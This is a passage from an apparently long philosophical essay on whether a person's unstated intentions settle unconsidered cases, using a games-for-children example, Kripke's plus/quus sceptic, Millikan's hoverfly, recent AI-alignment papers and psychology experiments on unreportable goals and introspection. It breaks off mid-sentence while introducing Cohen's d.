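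The answer can also depend on how someone puts the question. If the game is poker for matchsticks, the speaker says no when asked "May he teach them to gamble?" but yes when asked "May he teach them a card game where they bet matchsticks and practise counting?" Both descriptions are accurate, so there is no single answer he would have given, and anyone who picks one question as the real test is choosing the result. Dice for money is different, because a speaker who refuses "gambling" will also refuse "a counting game in which the winner keeps everyone's pocket money".

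The speaker may also learn something while answering. If he has never heard of hazard, he has to learn that it is a dice game, usually played for money, before he can give a useful answer. That seems harmless, because it only tells him which game the question is about. But suppose he also learns that children who play a certain card game tend to quarrel for days afterwards, and he says no. His intention may already have excluded that game, since he wanted the children to have a pleasant time. Yet there is no obvious point at which to stop adding facts. With each one, his answer becomes weaker evidence of what he intended and stronger evidence of what he would want if he were better informed, which Gabriel lists as a separate target for alignment.

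The speaker may change his mind even when the facts and the question stay the same. An hour ago he would have readily accepted matchstick poker. Now that someone has raised it, he thinks it over, imagines his sister's face and decides against it. His "no" is a new decision, and he would be wrong to say he had meant to exclude the game all along. If the teacher had already started a round, the speaker could ask him to stop but could not fairly accuse him of disobeying. A refusal based on an earlier intention may look the same from outside as one that is a new decision, and the speaker himself may not know whether being asked produced his answer.

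The question can also interfere with what it is supposed to measure. If the teacher asks "Do you mind if I show them how to cheat at cards?", the speaker may reply that he had better read them a story instead. He has learned something about the teacher, and his reply doesn't mean that he never wanted the children to learn a game. Or he may have a headache when the question comes and say no to everything. He would then have refused even chess, which his order did not exclude.

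These failures suggest that what he would have said is evidence of his intention but does not by itself determine whether a game satisfies it. He would refuse dice for money because he does not want the children to gamble, just as someone would jump into the water because he cares about the person drowning. An answer caused by a headache or a leading question is weak evidence of what he meant by the order. A developer who asks people about unconsidered cases should therefore vary the questions, record what information each one gives, and look for the concerns behind the answers.

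### Gaps in a plan

People may often have no intention that settles a case they never considered. On Bratman's account of intentions, plans are partial by design. People have little time to deliberate and cannot foresee much of what will happen, so they settle some matters now and leave others for later. The later choices must fit the rest of the plan. If the speaker has arranged dinner for six o'clock, he cannot consistently fill in his plan with a game that lasts until eight. But the rest of the plan usually leaves several possibilities open, and he has not mentioned a choice among them because he has not made one.

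A plan can be partial in two ways. The speaker may not mind which ordinary board game the teacher picks, so draughts and ludo both satisfy his intention. Similarly, in an example from the *Philosophical Investigations*, tennis has no rule about how high a player may throw the ball, so any height is allowed. Alternatively, there may be no answer to whether a particular game would satisfy him. A training target should treat these cases differently. Equal rewards for draughts and ludo represent his intention correctly, but any definite score for a game whose status is unsettled adds something his intention does not contain.

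If the holder of an intention later decides a case it left open, he is making a new decision. Wittgenstein says that if someone else drew a sharp boundary around the concept of a game, he could not acknowledge it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one. The sharper concept would be similar to his but not the same.

### Four games

We need some facts about the household to sort particular games. Suppose the children are six and nine, the family has a garden, and the speaker wants the children happily occupied until dinner. He doesn't gamble, and he has never made up his mind about video games.

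| Game | His concern for the children | Household custom | His purpose | His answer if asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice for money | Counts against it | Nobody teaches children to gamble | Serves it | No, however one describes the game | Excluded |
| Chess | Gives no reason to object | Families often teach it | Serves it | Yes | Included |
| Rough ball game | Depends on how rough it is | A few knocks are normal | Serves it unless someone gets hurt | Varies with the description | Open |
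| Video game | Gives reasons on both sides | None yet | Serves it | He would have to make up his mind | New decision |

His intention excludes dice for money, even though the game serves his purpose, because his concern for the children, the household's customs and his likely answers all count against it. The exact amount of money at stake does not matter. His intention does not exclude every game with dice, however. It includes snakes and ladders, and it may leave open whether dice played for matchsticks is acceptable.

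The intention covers chess because chess serves his purpose and conflicts with nothing he cares about. If he had wanted to tire the children out, a running game would have been the better choice. Chess would not have satisfied that intention, even though the teacher could truthfully have said that he had shown them a game.

In the rough ball game example, the speaker's intention clearly allows gentle catch and rules out rugby tackles on the patio. But when a nine-year-old is knocking over a six-year-old who is still laughing, there may be no fact about whether this is the sort of game the speaker meant. The teacher can then use his judgement. If he stops the game or lets it run a little longer, the speaker may wish he had done otherwise but has no grounds to say that the teacher disobeyed.

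The speaker's intention also doesn't settle the case of the video game, but for a different reason. He knows the children would enjoy it, but he worries about how much time they spend on screens, and he has put off deciding for months. A teacher who switches on the console makes that decision for him, so the teacher ought to ask first or choose chess.

So the order has definite content, but it doesn't settle every game. It can settle whether dice for money is allowed and still leave the console open. How firmly it settles a game is also a matter of degree. Some verdicts hold under every plausible account of what he cared about and every fair way of asking, while others hold only under some.

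New decisions can also become part of what later orders mean. Suppose the teacher asks about the console and the speaker decides against it. If he says "Show the children a game" again the following week, his intention excludes video games, even if he isn't thinking about them when he speaks.

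## Is there any fact about which rule a person means?

The case against teaching the children to gamble relied on facts about the speaker: what he cared about, which customs he took for granted and what he would have said if asked. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines a sceptic who could accept every such fact and still deny that they settle what the speaker meant. Kripke drew the argument from Wittgenstein's remarks on rules, though he doubted that Wittgenstein would have approved of his version. If the sceptic is right, no intention is determinate, however carefully the person has thought about it.

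### Plus and quus

Kripke's main example is addition, which seems as definite as a rule can be. Suppose Jones has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. The sceptic says that she should have answered 5. He does not dispute the arithmetic. He suggests that Jones has always used "plus" for a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

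x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum Jones has ever done fits this suggestion. For example, 20 and 30 make 50 under either function. If she meant quus all along, she must now answer 5 to be faithful to what she meant.

Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy. But if it is false, some fact about Jones ought to make it false, and the sceptic lets her look for that fact anywhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that the sceptic grants her a perfect memory and complete knowledge of her past behaviour and thoughts. He is asking whether there was any fact about what she meant, not whether she can remember it. He starts with the past only because he and Jones must understand each other's present words in order to argue. If he is right about the past, the same conclusion applies to what she means now.

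Jones may reply that she learned a general procedure, not a list of sums. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. But perhaps by "count" she has always meant a procedure that gives 5 if either of the heaps had 57 or more marbles, and the ordinary total otherwise. If she explains what she means by "count", the sceptic can reinterpret the explanation too. Pointing to a mental image or a special feeling will not help her, since it could accompany quus as easily as plus.

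The sceptic can treat the order about the game in the same way. Perhaps the speaker never minded gambling, only "quambling", which covers all the gambling he has come across but not the dice game the teacher has just started, in which case his protest would be mistaken.

A good reply must meet two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls extensionality and normativity. Extensionality, which hardly anyone disputes, requires that the fact about Jones determine the correct answer in every case: 4 for 2 + 2, 110 for 55 + 55 and 125 for 68 + 57. Normativity requires that the fact explain why she *ought* to answer 125, given what she meant, and not merely predict that she will. Some philosophers think that meaning something creates real obligations, some deny it, and others ask only that her answer not be "an unjustified leap in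 the dark". The sceptic can state his challenge with extensionality alone, so denying normativity does not answer him.

### What the person would do

One reply is that Jones means plus because she is disposed to give the sum when someone asks for it. Nobody asked her yesterday, but she would have said 125 if they had.

But some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them. She is not disposed to give their sum, so a version of quus that differs from addition only for those numbers fits all her dispositions. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there, so perhaps Jones is likewise disposed to add numbers she could not live long enough to read. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could break there without any change in its nature, whereas Jones might need a brain the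 size of the universe to add those numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we would not say she has that ability now.

Systematic mistakes raise another difficulty. Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means, he means a function for which 28 is correct, and he has not made a mistake.

Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that only some dispositions count towards what a person means. Jones must be clear-headed, with nothing interfering with her thinking, and her proportion of wrong answers must fall towards zero as she does more sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed Jones who gives the sum might mean plus and be right, or mean something like quus and be wrong. Warren could rule out quus by stipulating that she means plus in normal conditions, but what makes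 it true that she means plus is what he set out to explain. Henry Jackman argues that an account based on all of a person's dispositions together, instead of those attached to a single word, would survive Kripke's objections. Such an account could at least use Smith's willingness to count on his fingers as evidence against his answer of 28.

The advice to ignore what the speaker says when he has a headache is circular in the same way, because we ignore it only if we already have some idea of what he wants.

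A parent can judge a children's game in a minute, but a rater whose AI system has written a program of ten million lines could never read it all. As with numbers too long to read, she therefore has no disposition to approve or reject the whole program. If her intention still covers the program, something other than her verdict on it must make this so.

### The more natural rule

Quus seems a worse candidate than plus because it contains an arbitrary exception. David Lewis argued in 1983 that this is the right answer to the sceptic. Nothing in Jones amounts to an intention to do different things with large numbers, so she intends to add. Lewis's argument requires some properties to be objectively more natural than others. Suppose a thing is "grue" if it is green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Until that date, everything people have said with the word "green" fits grue just as well.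 On Lewis's view, the word refers to green because green is more natural, and he says that quadding is likewise "worse by a disjunction".

Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness applies both to the properties in laws of nature and to mathematical functions. Others object that Jones knows what she means without working out which function is most natural. Lewis could answer that naturalness settles what she means whether or not she thinks about it, but this doesn't explain why she is usually the authority on her own meaning. More recently, James Shaw has kept Lewis's idea but dropped its metaphysics. He argues that Jones means addition because it is, in the everyday sense of the words, the most regular and uniform way to continue from her clearly good answers.

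Either version would rule out quambling, but neither helps much when both rival rules are ordinary. A wish that the children not lose money is about as natural as a wish that they not come to like betting, and which wish the speaker had depends on him.

### A basic fact, or agreement with others

Some philosophers hold that Jones's meaning plus is a fact in its own right, which nobody can restate in terms of behaviour, brain states or anything else more basic. Kripke called this reply desperate because it leaves the fact mysterious, and he doubted that any finite state of mind could exclude every quus-like reading. Boghossian answered that Kripke needed to show that such facts are objectionably strange, and never did. According to John McDowell, the sceptic wrongly assumes that Jones must interpret whatever she has in mind before it can determine which answers are right. If she can understand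 a rule without interpreting anything, the regress of interpretations never starts. Alexander Miller (2024) applies this approach to intentions, treating it as a basic fact that Jones intends to add when she uses the plus sign. In Crispin Wright's version, a person's own best judgement helps determine what she intends.

This position may be correct, but it is of little practical use. Even if it is a basic fact that the speaker's intention excludes poker for matchsticks, a developer still does not know where to look for that fact.

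In the solution that Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, no fact about Jones makes it true that she means plus, but other people may still say that she does, provided her answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes look like slips. Talking this way is useful because it helps a customer who wants five apples find a grocer who counts the way he does.

But the sceptic can also ask what makes it correct to say "Jones means plus". The encyclopedia gives the example of Glenn, who says "Let's write a fugue!" His remark may be correct whenever he plans to write a fugue, or it may be correct if he plans to write a fugue before a certain date or a novel after it. If no fact about Glenn or his community decides between these conditions, it does not help to say that he was expressing a plan and not stating a fact. His community, like Jones, has only a finite history. The communal solution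 also fits the cook's case poorly, because hardly anyone else remembers how her grandmother's soup tasted.

Hannah Ginsborg looks for a middle way, on which Jones means plus if she is disposed to give sums and takes her answers to be appropriate, without first grasping a rule that makes them so. This describes the cook well, since she tastes a spoonful and judges that it is wrong without having in mind a standard she could name. But the answers Jones takes to be appropriate fit both plus and a version of quus that differs from plus only at numbers she will never reach.

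Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, asks how creatures like us could have come to follow rules that they cannot define, such as the rule for calling something a game. His account begins with sensitivity to patterns, such as that of a pigeon that learns to peck at triangular doors. The pigeon cannot think about triangularity itself and try to judge it correctly. Acting together brings people closer to doing so. Two children who build a tower together must each recognise what kind of thing they are doing and expect the other to recognise it too. People also teach one another, and they come to assume that if two of them classify something differently, at least one is wrong. They need not think about the rule each time. Pettit compares them to a cowboy who lets the cattle follow their noses and intervenes only when one strays. The speaker who protested about dice may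 likewise have relied on his standards without thinking about them until something went wrong.

Pettit helps explain how a standard that nobody can define might still guide someone. It is less clear whether he answers Kripke's sceptic, who can ask which pattern the two children picked up from their few examples. If both picked up the same quus-like pattern, they would have no disagreement to notice. Miller has also suggested that Pettit's approach may be circular, because it may assume the rule-following ability it is supposed to explain.

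### Millikan's unexpressed purposes

Ruth Garrett Millikan's *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990) starts from the idea that meaning to follow a rule is having the purpose of following it. If Jones gives a wrong answer, she has failed to achieve her purpose. Her purpose therefore sets a standard that her dispositions can fall short of.

Millikan concludes that "root purposes must be unexpressed purposes", meaning that a person must have some purposes she does not represent to herself in words or images. If she does represent a purpose, the representation does not determine how she should use it, so she also needs the purpose of letting it guide her in one way and not another. If she had to represent that second purpose too, she would need a third, and so on without end.

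She thinks these are biological purposes. Hearts both pump blood and make a noise, but their purpose is to pump blood, because only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and passed them on.

Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. The biologists Collett and Land found that it does not turn towards the female but flies off in a straight line to intercept her. Females are all about the same size, so the male first sees one from about 0.7 metres away, and they cruise at about 8 metres per second. Since his own acceleration is roughly constant, he can calculate the turn, so to speak, from the position and speed of her image on his retina:

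turn = angle of the image − (angular velocity of the image)/10 ± 180°

If the image is 60 degrees off centre and moves at 100 degrees per second, the formula gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, a turn of 130 degrees. The fly almost certainly does not represent this formula. It has a mechanism that spread through the species partly because it made earlier males conform to the formula and so catch females.

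Millikan then introduces a "quoverfly" rule. Suppose no female's image has ever crossed a male's retina in a certain direction at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. A rule of doing nothing in that range and following the formula otherwise fits every successful chase in history. But the exception never helped a male catch a female, so we can drop it without weakening the explanation of his ancestors' success. Similarly, a red coat with a fur lining keeps its wearer warm because of the lining, not the colour. The hoverfly's purpose is therefore to follow the formula, even at speeds no hoverfly has encountered.

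Suppose that all hoverflies have a blind spot at those speeds and stay where they are. Their dispositions then match the quoverfly rule exactly. Yet staying put never helped their ancestors to reproduce, so their purpose is still to follow the formula, and they fail to achieve it. In the same way, Millikan can say that what people mean to do can go beyond what they are disposed to do, which allows for Smith's mistakes and for numbers that Jones could never add.

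Nobody inherits a mechanism for addition, let alone one for choosing children's games, so Millikan also needs purposes that individuals acquire by learning. A rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating something avoids that taste from then on. It inherits this purpose in a general form, so a rat that falls ill after eating soap acquires the purpose of avoiding the taste of soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before. The new purpose follows logically from the inherited one and the rat's experience. A circus poodle that rides a bicycle to get its dinner is also riding on purpose, though its ancestors never saw a bicycle. In people, inherited ways of forming concepts combine with lessons in arithmetic to determine what they mean by "plus". Millikan argues that ordinary intentions must be biological purposes of this sort, because otherwise the system of belief, desire and inference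 would produce them only as an accidental by-product of evolution.

A learned purpose can also be useless or harmful. If an infection caused the rat's illness, the rat still acquires the purpose of avoiding soap. It might likewise learn to avoid corn and starve. On this account, a quarrel that happened to follow a harmless card game could give the speaker a definite intention to keep his children away from that game.

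Millikan only sketches the human part of her account, leaving psychologists to find the inherited rules and explain how schooling produces the capacity to mean plus. She also admits she assumes a real difference between natural properties and artificial ones like grue. Without that difference, the sceptic could insist that the quoverfly rule is the simple one and that the hoverfly rule contains the exception. So she needs something like the naturalness Lewis uses to interpret a speaker's words, though she uses it to explain why a mechanism survived.

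History may also fail to settle which of several natural descriptions is correct. When a frog catches a fly, it gets a fly, some food and certain protein molecules, and its eye could be said to detect any of these. Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, concedes that there is probably no principled way to decide how abstract the description should be. A trait can also be selected under competing pressures, as with the peacock's tail, whose size and shape are a compromise between flying and attracting a mate. She replies that these uncertainties are limited. The frog's eye certainly does not have the job of detecting a shadow on the retina, because the shadow plays no part in how catching the fly feeds the frog. She adds that weak evidence about the past does not make the past indefinite.

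If she is right, this is a good enough reply to Kripke's sceptic, whose argument needs every rule to be in doubt. But some of the local uncertainties matter for training. Suppose the speaker came to dislike gambling as a boy because his father lost the family's savings and could think of nothing but the next bet. If the losses and the obsession always went together, his history may not settle which of them he objects to, or whether he would mind people playing dice for matchsticks. A reward model would still give that game a definite score.

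### Written targets have the same problem

The sceptic's argument gives developers no reason to think that written rules are safer to train on than unspoken intentions, because it applies to both. The sceptic's own example is a rule that Jones learned at school. Boghossian pointed out that sceptical arguments of this kind work against anything with content, whether a sentence or a thought. A rubric that says "must not teach gambling" is therefore as open to the sceptic's doubts as an unspoken wish that nobody should teach the children to gamble.

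Like Ryle's regress, Millikan's implies that a rubric depends on something outside it, in her case the unexpressed purpose of taking its words in a certain way. The sceptic's argument is not a good reason to write a target down, but there may be others, such as that colleagues can read it, argue about it and notice when someone changes it.

The sceptical argument is not a reason to stop talking about intentions. Kripke himself called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and a sceptic who accepted it could not mean anything by his own argument. No reply to the sceptic has won general agreement. Still, anyone who doubts that a particular intention is determinate needs a reason specific to that intention, such as two concerns that its holder has never had to separate.

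### Two questions about the same examples

Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that Jones means plus, which is a question about determinacy. Someone who has seen only a few of her sums might instead ask which function she means, a question about identifiability.

Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026), in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, give a good example of the observer's problem. A teacher writes 2, 4, 8 and asks for the next number. A pupil who thinks that the rule is doubling will say 16, and one who thinks that it is to add 2 and 4 by turns will say 10. But the formula

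f(n) = 1165n³ − 6989n² + 12814n − 6988

also gives 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and its next value is 7004. If the teacher now says "I was doubling", the pupil has what he needs. The sceptic is no further forward, because he will ask what made it true that she meant doubling. Conversely, even a complete answer to the sceptic would not tell the pupil which rule this teacher had in mind. Proofs that many different rewards fit the same behaviour concern the pupil's problem, and they hold even if the person's goal is perfectly definite.

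Writers on AI often treat the question of how to choose a continuation and the question of what makes it correct as one. Ghojogh and Ghojogh use Kripke's sceptic to motivate a method for predicting the next dataset in a series. The method summarises each dataset in a list of statistics, extends the trend in those statistics and keeps the prediction close to the average of the past. This is a reasonable way to choose a continuation when nothing else is available, but it does not explain what would make a continuation correct. They say that correctness depends on training, practice and correction, yet their method uses only past data and involves no correction by anyone.

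In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) compare a language model's training data to Jones's past sums. They trained models to add numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer ones. Accuracy was almost perfect within the trained range and collapsed beyond it, "as the plus/quus problem predicts". They also tried six remedies from earlier work, many of which extended the range, but accuracy still collapsed beyond it.

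But the sceptic makes no prediction about anybody's answers. Jones gives the correct sum every time, and the sceptic still doubts that she means plus. He would say the same about a model that never failed at any length. To count the models' answers as errors, the experimenters had to assume that their own plus sign meant addition. They found that these models did not learn a procedure that works at every length, which is an important fact about learning from finite data. Their practical advice, which does not depend on Kripke, is to test separately whether a model can state the general formula behind a word problem and whether it can apply that formula to new numbers. Such a test could catch a model that has the right rule but applies it unreliably.

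### A Wittgensteinian approach to alignment

Perez Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, draw practical advice from Wittgenstein's remarks on rules. They define the alignment problem as machines behaving in ways that defy our expectations, and they prefer to study performance rather than goals or mental states. They hold that a rule never fully determines how to apply it, even in mathematics, and that people mostly apply rules the same way because they have shared training and similar psychological, social and cultural influences. Machines follow formal instructions without those influences.

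Perez Escobar and Sarikaya think that more precise instructions will never be enough. A system told to pack as many oranges as possible into a space may crush them. The programmer can forbid crushing, or list in advance everything else she cares about, but she will always leave something out, and people from different backgrounds will understand her list differently. So they recommend three further methods. Systems should watch people who understand one another give and carry out commands in many contexts, and should take account of who those people are. Trainers should tell a system whether it has done well but not why, because it could misapply the explanation too. And developers should build different systems for different kinds of people.

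Much of this is sensible. Examples from many contexts help with the pupil's problem, since each new context can rule out some readings of a command. Information about the people involved would have helped the games teacher who grew up where small children play dice, and training by verdicts would suit the cook.

The advice to withhold explanations is harder to defend. If a trainer rejects the crushed oranges without explanation, the system cannot tell whether she minded the wasted juice or the mess on the floor. It has to interpret her verdict as much as it would an explanation, and an explanation could distinguish cases that have not come up yet. The focus on performance has a similar problem. A system that steers children away from losing money and one that steers them away from betting could behave identically in every context anyone had tried.

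The contrast between people and machines is also overstated for systems that learn. Human writing and feedback shape how a language model responds to an order, so social and cultural influences affect it too. Perez Escobar and Sarikaya accept that a machine can become sensitive to context, but only when further symbols encode that context. In their own training methods, they assume that it can learn a good deal this way.

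Other readers of Wittgenstein deny that performance is enough for following a rule. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a machine can match the pattern of addition without following the rule, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Barman and colleagues similarly contrast a speaker, whom other people continue to correct, with a model that is tested only against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements. A developer may not care whether her system is really following a rule, as long as it reliably does what people want. Correction still matters to her, because past judgements may not settle a new case.

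Perez Escobar and Sarikaya accept that none of their methods solves this problem. In their example, chess players have one minute for each move, and a player accidentally knocks over some pieces and has to put them back. If neither the rules nor past practice settles whether the minute keeps running, nobody can discover the answer by studying earlier games more closely, so someone has to decide.

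## What does psychology show about goals that people cannot report?

If someone cannot report a goal, an observer needs another way to tell that she has it. Suppose a cook always adds a bay leaf to her grandmother's soup. She may want a particular flavour, or she may add the leaf out of habit whenever the pot boils. She may not know which, so asking her might not help.

Experiments on cases like this bear on three separate claims: that a goal guides the behaviour, that the person cannot report the goal, and that the goal is specific enough to settle new cases, such as whether thyme would do instead of bay. The third claim is the most demanding. Evidence for one claim may not establish the others.

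### Making the outcome worthless

One could ask the cook to make the soup for a guest who hates bay. If she adds the leaf for its flavour, she should leave it out, but if she adds it from habit, she will probably put it in anyway. In the early 1980s the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed a similar test for rats, called outcome devaluation.

An experimenter trains an animal to press a lever for food. She then takes the lever away and makes the food worthless to the animal, for example by pairing it with a toxin. Finally, she gives the lever back and counts the presses without delivering any food. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, an animal performs a goal-directed action with a representation of the goal in memory, but performs a habit more automatically. A goal-directed animal should therefore press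 less as soon as it stops wanting the food. If the animal keeps pressing, the food's current value is not motivating it, as *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains.

The experimenter withholds the food in the last step because even a habitual animal could otherwise learn that pressing now brings something unpleasant. Some of the rats in *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* seem to have learned this way. After illness had put them off their food, they kept pressing a lever that delivered nothing, and cut back only when it started to deliver the food again.

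While the lever delivered nothing, the rats that had been ill visited the food tray less than rats whose food had never made them ill. They evidently no longer wanted the food, and this changed their visits to the tray but not their lever pressing. An observer who counted only lever presses might have concluded that they had no goal. Passing the test is therefore good evidence of a goal, but failing it is evidence only about the behaviour tested.

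The test can also reveal part of a goal's content. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had two levers that produced different foods. The experimenters let them eat their fill of one food, then gave them access to both levers for five minutes without delivering any food. The rats pressed the lever for that food less than the other. A general loss of appetite would not have made them favour one lever, so they must have remembered which lever produced which food. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* found a similar result with two flavours of a nutritional drink. After brief training, mice pressed less if they had just filled up on the flavour they had worked for than if they had filled up on the other.

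So an experimenter can discover that an animal wants a particular food, not just any food, even though the animal cannot say so. But she has to test one contrast at a time. The experiment showed that the mice cared about flavour, but it would take another to find out whether they would have accepted the same flavour at half the sweetness. A person's goals involve many more contrasts than a mouse's.

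The test also depends on choosing the right outcome to make worthless. A man who still buys a board game every Christmas, ten years after his children left home, may be following a habit, or he may like having the games in the house. If he likes having them, his children's departure did not remove what he wanted.

The test also does not show that anyone is unable to report a goal. Rats cannot report anything, and a person who passed might be able to say exactly what she was doing.

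### Knowing that a string is right without knowing why

Research on implicit learning, or learning without awareness of what one has learned, bears more directly on what people can say. In the late 1960s the psychologist Arthur Reber had people study strings of letters that obeyed an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letters may follow which. *Unconscious knowledge* gives "xmxrttvtm" and "vtvtm" as examples of strings from one such grammar. In a typical experiment, participants study some strings, are told that the strings obeyed rules, and then sort new strings by whether they obey those rules. They do better than chance, although they cannot state the rules.

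In one experiment quoted in the survey, participants were right 65% of the time even when they said they were literally guessing, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more accurate when they were more confident. That result came from only ten people, whose scores varied widely, but it illustrates how people can know something without being aware that they know it.

Zoltán Dienes and Ryan Scott later separated two kinds of knowledge in these experiments. *Learning simple and complex artificial grammars* describes structural knowledge as knowing how the studied strings are built, and judgement knowledge as knowing whether a new string is built the same way. Dienes and Scott asked participants what each answer was based on. A participant who says she guessed is aware of neither kind. If she says she used intuition, she is aware that the string is right but not why. If she cites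 a rule or a remembered string, she is also aware of some structure.

Some participants also had to produce random numbers as a second task. According to a summary in *Manipulating attentional load in sequence learning through random number generation*, the extra task did not make people any worse at sorting strings, but it did make them less likely to attribute their answers to conscious knowledge of the grammar's structure. People could therefore lose some of their ability to describe the grammar without losing the ability to apply it.

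The cook's judgements of her soup resemble intuition in this sense. In the laboratory study *Implicit and explicit learning of socio-emotional information in a dynamic interaction*, people who had interacted with a virtual avatar attributed about half of their decisions to strategies such as guessing or intuition.

Establishing what the participants have learned is harder. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that a person may sort strings by their resemblance to whole strings she remembers, or by her own simple rules about fragments. She then cannot report the experimenter's grammar because she never learned it. This matters for new cases, since resemblance and the grammar may agree on most strings but disagree on one that looks unfamiliar and still follows the grammar.

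*Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars* tried to rule out the simplest version of this objection. In its grammars, letters depended on other letters some distance away, so a string could break a rule even if every short fragment of it was acceptable. People who thought they were guessing still tended to pick the string that obeyed the grammar, so at least in this case they had learned more than fragments. They tended to pick it even when the experimenters asked for the string that broke the rules, which suggests that they could not consult their knowledge to control their choices.

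The participants had learned a standard that they could apply to new strings but could not describe, much like the cook's palate. Their goal, though, was to answer correctly, and they could have said so. These results therefore do not show that the participants had a goal they could not report.

### Wrong reasons for choices

People also give wrong reasons for their choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewers asked about it directly.

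In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon". Later, when asked to name a detergent, they were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, memorising the words doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked about the word pairs, about a third said that the pairs had probably affected them. But for some answers, many more students reported being influenced than could have been.

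Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices with general theories about what usually causes such choices, much as an outsider would. When the real cause is one that people expect, they explain the choice correctly, but they don't find the cause by introspection. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they thought people would be wrong, and that their own predictions about what would influence people were mostly wrong too.

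The stockings study has drawn the most criticism. Newell and Shanks repeat an argument first made by Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller in 1978. Shoppers usually examine items from left to right. If a shopper prefers each new pair whenever it is no worse than the one before, she will end up with the pair on the far right. Position then affects her choice only through the order in which she looks, and she is right to say she was judging quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that person's choice.

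This explains why a shopper might sincerely deny that position mattered, but not why she said her pair was better when all the pairs were identical. A philosopher's commentary on Newell and Shanks suggests that the experiment's design practically encouraged people to make something up, because they had no good reason to prefer any pair. Introspection might still work well when someone does have a reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that critics of introspection have confused the process of deciding with its causes, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. But Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences.

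Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested people who did have reasons for their choices. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes, which differed in nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 is perfect agreement. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of only 0.44. When participants chose between real films instead of hypothetical homes, the average correlation was 0.57.

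Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for guessing the weights accurately. The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the choosers' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. If choosers had relied only on common theories or on watching their own behaviour, the observers should have done about as well.

These results are the most encouraging in this literature for learning what people want by asking them. But the participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and the researchers gave them the list of attributes. The cook might also do well if given a list that included lemon. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured reliably predicted it.

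In most of these experiments, people failed to report a cause of their behaviour, not a goal. The shopper wanted the best stockings and could say so. The position of the stockings influenced her choice but was not something she wanted, so a reward model that learned to favour items on the right would have learned nothing about her intention.

One of Nisbett and Wilson's studies is more troubling for written criteria. Students watched a film of a teacher with a European accent, who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Those who saw the cold version found his accent irritating and said it had made them like him less, but it was his coldness that had made them dislike the accent. A developer who accepted their explanation might change the accent and keep the coldness.

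### Can a word puzzle give someone a goal?

Some psychologists have claimed that people can acquire and pursue a goal without noticing it. John Bargh, Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues published the best-known evidence in 2001. In their first experiment, 78 people solved a word-search puzzle containing either achievement words, such as "win", "compete" and "succeed", or neutral words, such as "carpet". People who had seen the achievement words found more words in the puzzles that followed. Bargh and his colleagues concluded that the first puzzle had activated an unconscious goal to perform well.

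A word that merely brings an idea to mind should have less effect as time passes, but the researchers held that a goal grows stronger until the person achieves it. In a later experiment, they made some people wait five minutes between the puzzles, and the effect more than doubled. Ruud Custers and Henk Aarts argued more generally in a 2010 review that people pursue an outcome without awareness if something brings it to mind and they associate it with positive feelings.

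Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could. Each participant drew a sealed puzzle from a box, so the experimenter could not know which kind it was. Among the 98 people analyzed, those who had seen achievement words found an average of 17.8 words, against 19.4 for the others. The difference was the opposite of what was predicted and small enough to be due to chance. A second experiment added the five-minute delay, during which people drew their family trees. Among the 66 people analyzed, both groups averaged 19.3 words.

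Psychologists usually express the size of such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary:

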